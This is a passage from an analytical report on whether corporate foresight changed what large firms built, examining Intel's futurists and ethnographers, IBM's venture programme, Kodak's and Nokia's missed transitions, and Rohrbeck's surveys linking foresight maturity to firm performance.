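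Intel's publicity is no more specific. The company also commissioned stories from professional writers for its Tomorrow Project, which Johnson led. The novelist Cory Doctorow wrote one about the death of passwords, as he recalls in Boing Boing's *Intel futurist Brian David Johnson heads to ASU's Center for Science* (2016). According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Hiring Sci-Fi Writers to Drive Technology?*, Intel said the first four stories were based on technologies already under development in its laboratories. Those stories therefore cannot have been the source of the technologies, though they may have helped engineers think about how people would use them.

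A speaker's biography in Iowa State University's *Technology in 2025* (2016) credits Johnson with "helping design over 2 billion microprocessors". This is a count of the chips Intel made and doesn't measure how much he changed them. The figure could be in the billions even if he had influenced only one small feature of a popular chip.

No Intel engineer or budget holder appears to have publicly named a feature, platform or sum of money that changed because of Johnson's work as futurist. Chipmakers keep their specifications secret, so he may have had more influence than outsiders can see. But publicity was part of his job from the beginning. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, wanted him to talk about the future with people outside the company. The reporter from Display Daily enjoyed one of his talks but noticed that he said very little about how Intel saw the future.

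### Television

Johnson and Bell made one claim that outsiders can partly check. They wrote in *Watching Viewers*, published in MIT Technology Review, that their research on television had "directly informed" the design of Intel processors in devices that ran Google's TV software and in the Boxee Box, which played internet video.

Bell had joined Intel's Digital Home Group in 2005. According to Experientia's *Intel*, she joked that she got the job by criticising Viiv, an Intel scheme to bring the personal computer into the living room. She objected that nobody wanted a television that crashed or needed new software. From that year, the group's ethnographers observed people watching television in India, Japan, Britain and the United States. Viewers asked for their normal broadcasts, programmes they had missed and recommendations from friends, but not for a computer.

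Bell was well placed to act on this. By 2009 she was leading "new product strategy and definition" for Intel's consumer electronics business, according to Stanford University's *Genevieve Bell* (2009). The timing also fits, since Intel introduced the first of a new family of consumer electronics chips three years after the fieldwork began (Intel, 2008).

The chips offer little support for the claim. The next model, the CE4100, powered the Google and Boxee devices. TechRadar's *How Intel plans to get inside your TV* describes it as broadly similar to the first. Its main improvements were faster graphics and the ability to decode two high-definition video streams at once. A second stream might help someone who wants to watch one programme while recording another, but television engineers would probably have wanted both improvements without any fieldwork.

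Google's software also went against the main finding. Bell and Johnson began their article by assuming that readers did not want a web browser on their televisions, yet Google TV came with the Chrome browser. Intel, which made the processor, could not decide what Google put on the screen.

The products failed quickly. In one quarter of 2011, customers returned more of Logitech's Google TV boxes than they bought, according to eWeek's *Google TV Revue Returns Greater Than Sales*. Logitech stopped making them, and its chief executive called the launch a "big mistake" (*Logitech says Google TV was a ‘big mistake’*, Los Angeles Times, 2011). That October Intel closed the Digital Home Group and stopped making chips for smart televisions. *Intel Focuses on Tablets, Winds Down Digital Home Group* (Shimpi, 2011) reported that the group's engineers moved to tablets. The failure does not count against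 the research, and may even support it, since viewers rejected a television that behaved like a computer. But it suggests that the research had not changed the finished product much.

Intel had meanwhile started a much bolder project. In 2011 it hired Erik Huggers from the BBC to run the Digital Home Group. At the BBC he had been responsible for the online catch-up service iPlayer. In The Next Web's *Inside OnCue* (2014), Huggers recalls that within three months he told Intel's board that selling television chips was a bad business. He and a few others proposed that Intel offer its own television service over the internet. The board agreed, and the team grew to almost 400 people in about 18 months.

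The service, OnCue, would have offered both live broadcasts and programmes viewers had missed, two of the three things people had told the ethnographers they wanted. Huggers does not mention the fieldwork, so this overlap does not show that it influenced him. He had already seen at the BBC how popular catch-up television was, and Bell had left the division the year before he arrived, when Intel put her in charge of a new research laboratory (Intel 2010).

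OnCue never went on sale under Intel. Paul Otellini, the chief executive who had hired Huggers, retired in 2013. His successor, Brian Krzanich, wanted to focus on chips for mobile devices and said Intel was not an expert in the content industry, according to eWeek's *Intel to Sell Internet TV Biz to Verizon*. In January 2014 he sold the business to the telecoms company Verizon for a reported $200 million, which Fortune (2014) put at a fifth of the original asking price. A few months later Verizon's chief executive also turned against the original plan because programmes cost too much, Cablefax's *Intel Media’s streaming technology* reports. The ethnographers had studied what viewers wanted, but the project's fate depended on what broadcasters would charge and who ran Intel.

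### The iPhone decision

Krzanich's hurry to get into mobile chips followed from a decision Otellini had made years earlier. Soon after Intel won the contract to supply processors for Apple's Macs, Apple wanted a chip for the still-unannounced iPhone. Otellini declined because Apple's price was below what Intel expected the chip to cost. He explained this in 2013, during his last month at Intel, in an interview that MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel* reproduces. In hindsight, he said, the cost forecast was wrong and the volume was "100x what anyone thought".

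Intel overestimated the chip's cost, which made the deal look unprofitable. It also underestimated how many would sell, so it didn't see how much profit it was giving up. If Apple had offered $10 for a chip that Intel expected to cost $12, Intel would have expected to lose $2 on each one, and selling 100 times as many would only have increased the loss. If the chip actually cost $8, Intel would have made $2 on each, and selling 100 times as many would have multiplied its profit by 100.

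Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel* argues that the chip must have been the XScale, which used a design from the British company Arm instead of Intel's own x86 design. Intel had acquired this line of chips in a 1998 legal settlement and found them more expensive to make than expected. Otellini's pessimism about Apple's chip may have come partly from this experience. He also told Corcoran (2007) that the phone business "didn't play to any of our strengths", so cost was not the only consideration.

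There is no evidence that Intel's foresight staff took part in the decision. Johnson was working at Intel but did not become its futurist until 2010, three years after the iPhone went on sale. Bell had finished her Asian study before the decision and knew how attached people were to their phones. But when Intel moved three of its anthropologists closer to product development in 2005, it put them in groups that dealt with the home, health and emerging markets. Otellini does not say that anyone brought him their research.

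It might not have changed Otellini's mind anyway. Fieldwork could have shown him that people would love a better phone, but not what the chip would cost Intel to make. A scenario in which the iPhone sold 100 times as many units as expected would have helped only if someone had also questioned the cost, though it might have prompted him to ask how low the cost would have to fall for the contract to be worthwhile.

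Foresight staff would have had more to contribute after the launch. Fortune reported that Renée James, then Intel's president, admitted in 2014 that the company "didn't appreciate that the iPhone was the advent of mobile" computing. She blamed the complacency that comes with success. Merritt's *Why Intel is not inside TVs, smartphones* (2011), published in EE Times, attributes Intel's failures in both markets to hubris. Neither explanation suggests that Intel lacked information about what people wanted.

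### After Bell and Johnson

The social research groups survived several reorganisations. About half of the original team left for product groups in the mid-2000s, and the rest had to find a new purpose. By February 2014 Bell was running a laboratory of about 100 researchers, according to Marshall University's summary of a *New York Times* article. Diane Bryant, who ran Intel's large data-centre business, said in the same article that Bell's organisation had shifted "our mind-set". Her praise carries some weight because she worked outside the laboratory, but it is evidence of changed beliefs, and she did not name a product.

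Bell later became a vice-president in Intel's Corporate Strategy Office, where she still had a team of social scientists, according to Girl Geek X's *Genevieve Bell*. In 2017 she moved to the Australian National University.

Johnson left Intel around the start of 2016 to become futurist in residence at Arizona State University, as ASU News announced in *Futurist Brian David Johnson leaves Intel, joins ASU* (2015). It is unclear whether Intel appointed another futurist. At the university he ran a laboratory that adapted his method to threats such as attacks on artificial intelligence. Twice a year it invited soldiers, officials and company staff to imagine the dangers of the next decade, and wrote up the process so that others could use it.

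## How IBM, Kodak and Nokia acted on their own forecasts

Intel's social researchers could recommend a product, but they had no money to build one. In 2000 IBM gave a senior executive a budget and the authority to start businesses that its divisions had neglected. Kodak and Nokia also struggled to act on forecasts, with more at stake. People inside each company foresaw a technology that could replace its most profitable product, but both companies still lost that business.

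### The project that IBM's managers killed

In the 1990s IBM employed more than 400 planners. According to *Dynamic Capabilities at IBM* (Harreld, O'Reilly and Tushman, 2007), their main job was to "poke holes in the thinking of general managers". When Lou Gerstner became chief executive in 1993, the company was close to failure, and he found "file drawers full of winning strategies" that nobody was carrying out.

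In 1999 Gerstner threw one unit's strategic plan across the desk to Bruce Harreld, his head of strategy, and said it wasn't worth the paper it was printed on. Harreld replied that the unit's leader had surely not written it, and Gerstner admitted that he hadn't written such plans either when he ran a business group. Harreld tells this story as a co-author of the article. It helps justify the reforms he later led, but it also reflects badly on the department he was running at the time.

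That September Gerstner learned that division managers had killed a promising project on computing for biotechnology and the life sciences. He sent his senior team a scathing memo asking why IBM kept missing new industries. *Meeting the Challenge of Corporate Entrepreneurship* (Garvin and Levesque, 2006) describes how a task force then interviewed people from struggling start-ups inside IBM and compared the company with Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and venture capital firms.

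The task force found six causes. IBM rewarded managers for short-term results, concentrated on its existing customers and products, and preferred steady profits to growth. It relied on financial data, which could not yet exist for a new market. It had no process for choosing, funding and closing new businesses, and few people who knew how to start one. Only the reliance on financial data had much to do with foresight. Someone at IBM had foreseen the life sciences market early enough to start a project, but the managers who controlled the money had stopped it.

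### How the venture programme worked

IBM called its solution the Emerging Business Opportunities programme. To qualify, a venture had to be a new business in a fast-growing field, not an improved version of an existing product, and it had to need help from several parts of the company. Such ventures were the most likely to be left without a division responsible for them, because no single division would get all the benefit.

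Gerstner thought the person in charge "can't be just some staff guy". In July 2000 he gave the job to John Thompson, who had spent 34 years at IBM and ran its software group, and promoted him to vice chairman. Thompson accepted on condition that he control some money himself, and IBM set aside $100 million. Harreld took over when Thompson retired in 2002.

The company's top executives chose the first venture leaders themselves, partly because the divisions did not want to release experienced managers. Some of the managers were reluctant too, and one compared the move to joining a minor-league team after playing in the major leagues. A typical leader had only four or five direct staff and had to borrow everyone else, so knowing whom to ask mattered. The leaders reported to the head of the relevant business group but also answered to Thompson.

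Every month Thompson or Harreld spent several hours going through each venture's plan with its leader, in meetings the participants called "root canals". The ventures had few sales at first, so IBM judged them by milestones such as the number of customer trials. Its finance staff checked spending against the same milestones. If a venture with $10 million for the year had planned six customer trials by June but had run only two and spent $2 million, the division paying for it was probably holding back the money. An IBM finance executive called this "a foul" and said it showed up only when people reviewed trials and spending in the same meeting.

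Harreld and colleagues also describe a separate $500 million Corporate Investment Fund, which IBM raised from existing units. Executives allocated it every quarter, so new ideas did not have to wait for the annual budget. Gerstner explained that managers under pressure to make a profit would otherwise be tempted to underfund projects whose benefits lay in the future.

IBM closed three of the first 25 ventures, according to Garvin and Levesque. Most of the others left the programme for ordinary business groups. In August 2003 Gerstner's successor, Sam Palmisano, suggested that headquarters might be "hugging" the ventures too closely, and Harreld moved out 14 of them almost overnight, asking only whether each had a clear leader and a clear strategy. Harreld then met each group's head twice a year to check that the ventures were not being smothered.

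The life sciences business is the strongest evidence that the programme changed what IBM built. Several earlier attempts to enter that market had failed, and managers had just cancelled another, so IBM would probably have stayed out for longer without Gerstner's intervention. The credit belongs to him as chief executive rather than to a foresight unit. He overruled the decision to stop and then created an office that could prevent similar decisions. Thompson and Harreld had decision-making authority that planners at Shell and Xerox never had.

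### How much of the $15 billion was new

O'Reilly, Harreld and Tushman (2009), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, credit the programme with more than $15 billion of growth between 2000 and 2005. Garvin and Levesque similarly report that the ventures brought in $6 billion of additional revenue in 2002, over $10 billion in 2003 and $15 billion in 2004.

IBM's accounts make it hard to believe that the ventures' $15 billion was all additional revenue. IBM reported that its total revenue rose by $13.2 billion, from $83.1 billion in 2001 to $96.3 billion in 2004. If the ventures had added $15 billion over those three years, revenue from the rest of the company must have fallen by almost $2 billion. Yet the rest of the company gained revenue from PricewaterhouseCoopers' consulting business, which IBM bought in 2002, and from the falling dollar, which raised the dollar value of sales outside the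 United States. Those sales made up 63% of IBM's total in 2004.

Some venture sales probably replaced other IBM sales. The ventures included Linux, a free operating system, and blade servers, which are thin computers that slot into a shared frame. A bank that spent $1 million on IBM's Linux servers might otherwise have spent it on IBM's older ones, in which case IBM's total revenue would not change. If the bank would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the sale would add $1 million to IBM's revenue. The programme would record $1 million of new business in both cases, so its revenue figure doesn't show how much the ventures added to IBM's total.

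Some of the Life Sciences unit's revenue may also have been existing business under a new label. In 2000, the year IBM formed the unit, the drug company Aventis signed a ten-year services contract with IBM worth $1.5 billion, according to IBM's own chronology (IBM, 2007). It is unclear whether the unit counted such contracts, but drug companies were evidently already buying a good deal from IBM. Estimates of the unit's size also vary. Its revenue had grown to more than $2 billion according to the 2007 article, while O'Reilly and colleagues put it at $5 billion two years later.

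Sources differ on the number of IBM ventures. Harreld and his co-authors wrote in 2007 that IBM had identified 18 opportunities between 1999 and 2005, while Garvin and Levesque counted 25 in about the same period. The total affects the failure rate. Three failures in 25 would be remarkably few for new businesses, and a high success rate may mean that IBM chose markets that were already growing.

The programme probably brought IBM into some markets earlier, and a few billion dollars of extra annual revenue seems plausible. The $15 billion figure is better understood as the size of the businesses that passed through the programme. Harreld, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, had run the programme, and his two co-authors were using it to illustrate their theory of how companies adapt, so all three had reason to present it favourably.

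### IBM's Global Technology Outlook

IBM had another group that looked ahead but did not fund anything. Its research division has produced the Global Technology Outlook every year since 1982. For the 2004 edition, staff looked two to ten years ahead for trends about to cross a threshold and asked which technologies would change IBM's business (IBM's *Global Technology Outlook* (2004)). IBM marked the slides "Do Not Distribute" but presented a version at a computing conference for physicists.

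IBM's *Global Technology Outlook 2011* (2011) describes a year of work and "extensive vetting" with Palmisano, the chief executive, after which the company used the study to choose its areas of investment. Ton Engbersen, a researcher at IBM's Zurich laboratory, wrote in the abstract of a 2010 talk that the study "helps drive" the $6 billion that IBM spent on research and development each year (Engbersen (2010), in *IBM Global Technology Outlook*). He did not identify any project that gained or lost money as a result.

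IBM is hardly more specific. It links the study to its analytics and cloud services and to recommendations about acquisitions, but does not name a company it bought as a result. By 2011 many technology firms were selling analytics and cloud computing, so an IBM planner could have recommended them without unusual foresight.

A better candidate is Watson, the question-answering computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The 2004 study had a section on the rapid growth of unstructured data, meaning text, images and other material that does not fit neatly into a database, and Watson worked by searching text. But the usual account of Watson's origin does not mention the study. In that account, the idea came from an IBM research manager who saw diners leave their tables in 2004 to watch a contestant's winning streak on television. The study may have made his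 colleagues more receptive to the idea.

The 2011 edition correctly predicted that computers would learn from unstructured data instead of relying on programmers for each task, although other companies built the most successful systems. It also predicted that a machine with a petabyte of working memory would be widely available by 2015, using a new kind of memory chip that would arrive on a large scale in 2014. Neither the machine nor the chips arrived on time. The first forecast would have given an executive a good reason to buy a company, but a product designed around the second would have been delayed by the lack of chips.

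IBM shared the study with customers and praised it for giving them an impartial view of the industry. This gave the research division a reason to keep producing the study even if it didn't influence IBM's budget. There is better evidence that the venture programme had influence, because records show its appointments, funds and closures.

### Kodak's forecasts of 1978 and 1981

Kodak had a good forecast and spent money on it. In August 1981 Sony demonstrated the Mavica, a camera that stored still pictures on a small magnetic disk and displayed them on a television. Vincent Barabba, then Kodak's head of market intelligence, recounts in his book *The Decision Loom* that a large retailer asked Kodak whether it should be worried, and that he carried out a major study with the chief executive's support.

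His group compared film with electronic photography on the factors that would decide how quickly people switched: the cost of equipment, the quality of pictures and prints, and whether cameras, screens and printers from different makers would work together. The group concluded that electronic photography could eventually replace film, but that these obstacles would all take time to overcome, which gave Kodak roughly ten years to prepare.

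The study was right about both the threat and the obstacles. Thirteen years later, in 1994, Kodak designed one of the first digital cameras for ordinary consumers, which Apple sold as the QuickTake 100. It cost about $750 and held only eight pictures at its best quality, which was far below film's. American film sales did not peak until around 2000, so the study's ten-year forecast underestimated how long film would last, though a company planning to replace its main business would rather be warned too early than too late.

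*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports forecasts from 1978, before Barabba's study, that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, which is almost exactly what happened. The paper draws on internal documents, annual reports and interviews with 23 former executives and technologists, who had spent nearly 24 years at Kodak on average. Kodak's leaders had at least two forecasts of a shift from film to digital, and the earlier one was more accurate about the date.

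The popular account blames Kodak's leaders for ignoring such warnings. *How Kodak Failed* (2018), an article by a consulting colleague of Barabba's, calls digital photography one of the most staggering missed opportunities in corporate history, because a Kodak engineer, Steve Sasson, had built the first digital camera in 1975. Critics also point to how Kodak used the technology in Advantix, a new film system that failed after the company spent more than $500 million developing and launching it in the 1990s. One Advantix camera had a digital screen for previewing each shot but still recorded the pictures on film.

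In *Learning by revisiting assumptions*, Barabba (2018) suggests that Kodak might have survived if it had kept checking its assumptions and adapting as it learned. He had left for General Motors in 1985, well before the ten years in his forecast were up. His advice is sensible for a forecast that depends on the price and quality of components, since both can be measured every year. But it assumes that a company that noticed the right moment could have made enough money from digital cameras, which Kodak's defenders deny.

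### Why Kodak's spending did not save it

Vinokurova and Kapoor show that Kodak made many attempts to adapt. It committed to putting electronics in its cameras by 1970, and its annual reports describe dozens of digital products over three decades. It hired two chief executives from outside with experience in electronics. In the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the digital camera market. It also tried to leave photography, most expensively by buying the drug company Sterling in 1988, and at one point invited other companies to buy it.

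The interviewees had an interest in showing that they had seen change coming. But the products, acquisitions and research spending are documented, and they rule out the simplest version of the popular story, that the companies did not see it coming.

For much of this period, Kodak lost money when it acted on its own forecasts, because few people wanted digital products yet. Meanwhile, film sales grew, with gross margins close to 70%. A manager who judged each business by its results would have invested in film every year until about 2000, and that choice would have looked right nearly every time.

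Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, sets out the economic argument in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. Only a few companies in the world had mastered the long series of precise chemical steps needed to make colour film, but many firms could buy the chips and lenses for a digital camera and assemble them. Kodak's skill in chemistry gave it little advantage in digital cameras, and its rivals kept prices low. By 2001 Kodak was reportedly losing about $60 on every digital camera it sold.

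Each roll of film also became more expensive to make as Kodak sold fewer of them. If a film factory has fixed costs of $100 million a year, those costs come to $1 per roll when it makes 100 million rolls and $4 when it makes 25 million. Kodak could cut costs by dropping some types of film, but Shih writes that this drove photographers, especially professionals, to digital cameras, which left even fewer rolls to spread the overhead across. For a while, film for cinemas kept the factories busy. When cinemas switched to digital projection, Kodak could not cut its costs fast enough, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

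Shih was defending a business he had run, and readers of his article challenged him. An engineer who had worked on digital imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997 replied that the crucial years came before Shih arrived. Another reader thought the worst damage came after he left, when cameras became part of phones and people began sharing pictures on social networks. That change would have hurt Kodak even if it had managed the move from film to digital cameras perfectly. Barabba's group had asked when electronic cameras would replace film, and a company preparing for that in 1981 would still have planned to sell cameras.

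In the 1990s, Kodak seems to have had more trouble closing new businesses than starting them. Garvin and Levesque blame the failure of its venture programme on senior managers who would not close poor performers, including ventures in copier services, floppy disks and pharmaceuticals. These ventures used up money and destroyed the programme's credibility.

Kodak also gave up the wrong business when it separated from Eastman Chemical, its profitable chemicals business, in 1994, while trying to pay off debts built up partly by buying the drug company Sterling. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film and survived, largely by using its knowledge of chemistry and thin films in other products, such as sheets for flat-screen televisions. Fujifilm's experience suggests Kodak could have made better use of its forecast by finding other customers for its chemists' work than by trying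 to win in digital cameras. But Fujifilm had some luck, since the market for flat screens grew quickly just as film collapsed. Vinokurova and Kapoor think Kodak had bad luck with Sterling, because the purchase set off a wave of mergers that left Kodak's drug business small by comparison.

### What Nokia foresaw

Nokia's research had changed its phones before. Garvin and Levesque report that in the early 2000s its staff studied how poor people in China, India and Nepal would use a mobile phone, and that its developers then made a picture menu for villagers who could barely read. The change helped Nokia sell more of the phones it already made.

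Nokia also anticipated the smartphone. Vecchiato, who studied Shell's investments in Russia, credits Nokia with seeing early that phones, computers and the internet would converge. Nokia's products support his account. In 1996 it released the 9000 Communicator, a phone that opened to show a keyboard and could send email and browse the web. Two years later it joined Ericsson and the British computer maker Psion in founding Symbian to develop an operating system for such phones. The three companies did this partly because they feared that Microsoft would otherwise dominate the market.

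Nokia's designers came close to what Apple later sold. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that Frank Nuovo, Nokia's former chief designer, still had slides of a phone his team had presented more than seven years before the iPhone. It had a colour touch screen above a single button, and the presentation showed it being used to find a restaurant and order lipstick. Ari Hakkarainen, a former Nokia manager, recalled in the New York Times in 2010 that the company had a working touch-screen phone with internet access in 2004. He said management cancelled it because it would be expensive to make and might fail.

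Both men spoke after the iPhone had succeeded, and journalists had no reason to ask about the other phones in the company's old presentations. The 2004 decision may even have been reasonable. Mobile internet connections were slow, and the touch screens then common in handheld devices responded to pressure, often from a stylus, and could not track several fingers at once.

Nokia predicted the smartphone better than the business around it. It correctly expected a computer company to challenge it, but it was watching Microsoft, and the successful challenges came from Apple and Google. Nokia had also competed mainly by making many models at low cost, whereas a smartphone became more valuable as independent programmers wrote more software for it. Programmers preferred systems that could run the same version of a program on every phone. By 2009 Nokia had 57 incompatible versions of its operating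 system, according to Yves Doz of the business school INSEAD.

### Why Nokia's phones did not change in time

Vinokurova and Kapoor counted more than 80 articles and books by scholars about Nokia's difficulties with smartphones. Two of the best known give fairly compatible explanations.

For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Vuori and Huy interviewed 76 people, including Nokia managers and engineers and some outside experts. They found that fear distorted what people told each other. Top managers feared falling behind competitors and disappointing investors, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers feared their superiors and promised more than Symbian could deliver. The top managers then believed they had more time than they did, and put more effort into the next phone than into a better operating system.

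Doz and Wilson (2017) argue in *Ringtone* that Nokia's 2004 reorganisation, which was meant to make the company more inventive, left its product groups competing for the same software engineers. The Symbian operating system suffered because each group wanted changes for its own phones and nobody had enough power to put the whole system first.

Memories of fear are hard to check, and former employees of a failed company may find it easier to blame frightening bosses than their own judgement. But if fear did leave Nokia's top managers misinformed about their own software, they would still have made bad decisions even if the company's planners had given them a perfect forecast and they had believed it.

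Nokia's existing business gave it little reason for alarm. It sold about 437 million phones in 2007 and made an operating profit of roughly €8 billion, while Apple sold fewer than four million iPhones. An operating system takes several years to write, so to be ready for the iPhone, Nokia would have had to start replacing Symbian in about 2004, when Symbian led the market. Nokia did not give up on Symbian until February 2011, when it chose Microsoft's system instead. In 2013 it announced that it would sell its phone business to Microsoft for about €5.4 billion.

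### Money, sponsors, timing and profit

A protected budget helped at IBM, but money alone was not enough at Kodak. In the 1980s Kodak accounted for about 2% of all industrial research and development in the United States. It could afford to develop digital cameras, and did, but its spending could not make a digital business as profitable as film. IBM had an easier task, because most of its ventures could use the salesmen, customers and engineers it already had, and a drug company that bought a computer for genetics would still buy IBM's other products.

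Nokia might have benefited more from IBM's arrangement. It had a small team working on Maemo, a Linux-based operating system, and in 2005 it sold a touch-screen internet tablet that ran Maemo. The tablet could not make ordinary phone calls, and Nokia did not release a Maemo phone until 2009. A vice chairman with his own budget and the power to take engineers from other groups, as Thompson had at IBM, could plausibly have got that phone released a couple of years earlier. It might not have beaten the iPhone, but it would have given programmers a reason to wait for Nokia.

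IBM also had to wait less time for results. Garvin and Levesque credit its ventures with billions of dollars of revenue within two years of Thompson's appointment, so a sponsor could show results before he retired or lost interest. Kodak needed someone to defend digital photography for more than twenty years, through several chief executives, while it lost money. Even an accurate forecast is unlikely to keep a project funded for that long.

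IBM's earlier failure may have been its greatest advantage. It had cut 125,000 jobs between 1986 and 1993, and by the time Gerstner wrote his memo, its managers had seen what happened when customers left. They had also accepted lower profit margins to move from selling machines to selling services. By contrast, Kodak's managers in 1981 and Nokia's in 2007 were asked to weaken businesses that had never done better.

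## Interviews, surveys and financial results across many firms

IBM, Kodak and Nokia became famous case studies because of how they fared, so they are a poor guide to what foresight usually does for a large company. A study of many firms can avoid this problem if the researchers choose the firms before anyone knows the results. Much of the multi-firm research on foresight comes from René Rohrbeck, a management professor who previously worked on innovation at Volkswagen and on foresight at Deutsche Telekom.

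### What users of foresight told interviewers

Rohrbeck and Gemünden (2011), in *Corporate Foresight*, held 107 interviews at 19 large companies, nearly all European, including Volkswagen, Philips and the fashion company Hugo Boss. Earlier researchers had relied on foresight staff, who may overstate the effect of their own work. Rohrbeck and Gemünden therefore held 42 of their interviews with people elsewhere in the companies who used the staff's findings.

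This was an improvement, but the users were unevenly spread across the companies. Nineteen of the 42 worked at Deutsche Telekom, whose laboratories funded Rohrbeck's research. At ten companies the researchers interviewed only one user, and at three they interviewed none.

Rohrbeck and Gemünden concluded that foresight staff help a company innovate in three roles. As initiators, they bring in ideas by looking for new customer needs, new technologies and competitors' plans. As strategists, they advise on which fields to enter and how to divide the research budget. As opponents, they challenge projects already under way. One company employed six people full-time mainly to do this. They attended project meetings and told the engineers what was already on sale in more advanced markets.

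The article doesn't show how many users could name a project that foresight had started, changed or stopped, because the researchers counted quotations instead of people or projects. One manager could account for a dozen quotations. Their categories add up to 263 quotations about initiating, 217 about strategy and 51 about opposing. They write that foresight "triggers the cancellation of projects", but they don't describe a cancelled project.

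The same imbalance appears in Rohrbeck's thesis, also published as *Corporate Foresight* (2011), which draws on the same interviews. He found 97 quotations about starting research projects, 76 about developing new businesses and 73 about changing the product range. He had no separate category for stopping anything. Foresight staff may rarely stop projects, or people may talk less about projects that never happened. The researchers were also studying innovation, which would have encouraged people to talk about new products.

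Volkswagen provides the most detailed example. Its sales in the United States were falling, so it sent 23 managers to live in the Los Angeles area for 18 months. They stayed with customers' families and interviewed community leaders. The company learned that most of its cars were not in the parts of the American market with the highest demand, and it introduced three new models there. After a similar project in China, it introduced four new models.

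In the published quotation about these seven cars, the words crediting the foresight project are in brackets because Rohrbeck added them. He knew the context and may well have been right. But a carmaker with falling sales would probably have launched new models anyway, so the project is more likely to have influenced which models it chose than whether it launched any. The managers Volkswagen sent to Los Angeles came from research, marketing, sales and other departments. Unlike a separate foresight unit, the group included some of the people who would have to act on the findings.

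An informant at an unnamed company made the stronger claim that, after a foresight project, the company had moved to smaller, four-cylinder engines "even though everyone was saying we were crazy". If opposition really was that strong, the company would probably have kept the larger engines longer without the project.

Another informant said that a hired foresight firm had predicted wars over water within 20 to 30 years, and that this led the company to enter water treatment. The company was probably General Electric. *Corporate Foresight*, a set of slides for a talk (Rohrbeck, 2018), attributes General Electric's purchases of the water companies Ionics and Zenon to its identifying water scarcity as a major trend in 2004. However, General Electric was already in the market, having bought BetzDearborn in 2002 and Osmonics in 2003, though the prediction may have encouraged it to buy more.

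The slides also credit Cisco's technology radar, a regularly updated list of trends, with identifying self-organising mobile networks two years before Cisco paid $480 million for Intucell, which specialised in them. The timing is consistent with the radar having influenced the purchase. But Rohrbeck and Gemünden found that a typical scanning team tracks between 200 and 400 technologies, so a company that makes many acquisitions will eventually buy something on its list, even if the list doesn't influence its choices.

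Some users valued foresight for reasons unrelated to products. At one energy company, foresight staff had studied the planned European market in emission permits and identified two rules that would affect the company, which then lobbied on both. It won credit for emission cuts it had already made. It also told politicians that the rule on permits for brown coal would cost it €200 million to €300 million, but it lost that argument. As at Shell, the foresight staff may have had a clearer effect on government than on what their company built.

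The head of another unit told Rohrbeck that its help with public relations and investors was its "life insurance", although challenging the innovation managers probably created more value. A unit can evidently survive for years without changing many products, so its survival is weak evidence that it influenced what the firm built.

### What managers think foresight is worth

Rohrbeck and Schwarz (2013), in *The value contribution of strategic foresight*, surveyed 77 large multinationals. Respondents said foresight helped them notice change, interpret and respond to it, influence other organisations, and learn. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2013), 42% of the best-performing firms fully agreed that foresight reduced uncertainty, revealed opportunities and threats for their products, and encouraged discussion of strategy. Among medium performers, 21% to 23% fully agreed, as did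 6% to 25% of low performers.

These answers show how managers felt about foresight, and even among the best performers most did not fully agree. It is also unclear whether foresight made the firms successful or whether managers judged it more generously because their firms were successful, since a manager whose company is doing well has little reason to criticise any of its departments.

Executives are less enthusiastic when asked specifically about scenario reports. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions surveyed 400 senior executives for *The value of strategic foresight*, and only a third considered their company's reports helpful for their decisions. The institute also found some evidence that foresight helped companies cope with shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

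Executives at large companies also seem to want foresight mainly for growth. They valued it more for securing a long-term competitive position than for anticipating global risks, according to the World Economic Forum's *With strategic foresight leaders can remain focused on opportunity* (2023). This could help explain why so few of the earlier quotations were about opposing projects, since a company that hires people to find opportunities is unlikely to reward them for arguing against its plans.

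### How Rohrbeck and Kum scored 83 firms

In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) examined whether foresight leads to higher profits. In late 2008 they invited 467 firms to answer a questionnaire, seeking European multinationals that already practised foresight and had annual revenue above €100 million. They received 135 replies and discarded 52 as incomplete or inconsistent, which left 83 firms. Seven years later they found profit figures for 70 of these, and only 42 were listed on a stock exchange.

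Popular summaries such as Futures Platform's *The ROI of Strategic Foresight* give the sample as 83 firms. The 2008 survey covered 83 firms, but neither comparison with later results used a sample of that size.

The questionnaire measured the maturity of a firm's foresight with 35 questions, which respondents answered on a five-point scale. Fourteen were about noticing change, nine about interpreting it and twelve about acting on it. The researchers averaged the answers in each group and converted each average into a level from 1 to 4. They took the lowest of the three levels as the firm's maturity, reasoning that weakness in one area limits the whole process.

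Another ten questions measured how much foresight the firm needed. Four were about how complex its surroundings were, for example whether it had many competitors, and six were about how quickly and unpredictably those surroundings changed. Here the researchers took the higher of the two levels, since either complexity or rapid change could make foresight necessary.

A firm counted as "vigilant" if its maturity matched its need and "neurotic" if it did more foresight than it needed. It was "vulnerable" if it fell one level short and "in danger" if it fell two or more levels short.

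A single answer could decide which group a firm was placed in. Suppose a firm needs level 3 and reaches it on noticing and interpreting change, but its twelve answers about acting on change add up to 35. Their average is 2.92, which counts as level 2, so the firm is classed as vulnerable. If the manager had scored one of those answers a point higher, the average would have been 3 and the firm would have been classed as vigilant.

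| Group | Foresight compared with need | Firms in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 | Average growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | equal | about 30 | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic | higher | about 13 | 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | one level lower | about 40, including firms in danger | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | at least two levels lower | counted with vulnerable firms | 9% | −1% |
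| All firms | | 83 | 12% | 25% |

For 2015, Rohrbeck and Kum also ranked each firm against others in its industry. They called the top fifth outperformers and the bottom fifth underperformers. In the profitability ranking, 63% of the outperformers had been vigilant in 2008, compared with 24% of the underperformers. None of the outperformers had been neurotic or in danger.

These percentages come from very few firms. Rohrbeck and Kum describe ten vigilant outperformers, so the 63% was probably ten firms out of 16. They called any difference of more than 15% "significant" without running significance tests. If the 24% was four underperformers out of 17, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. This is respectable evidence of a link, but it doesn't show what caused it.

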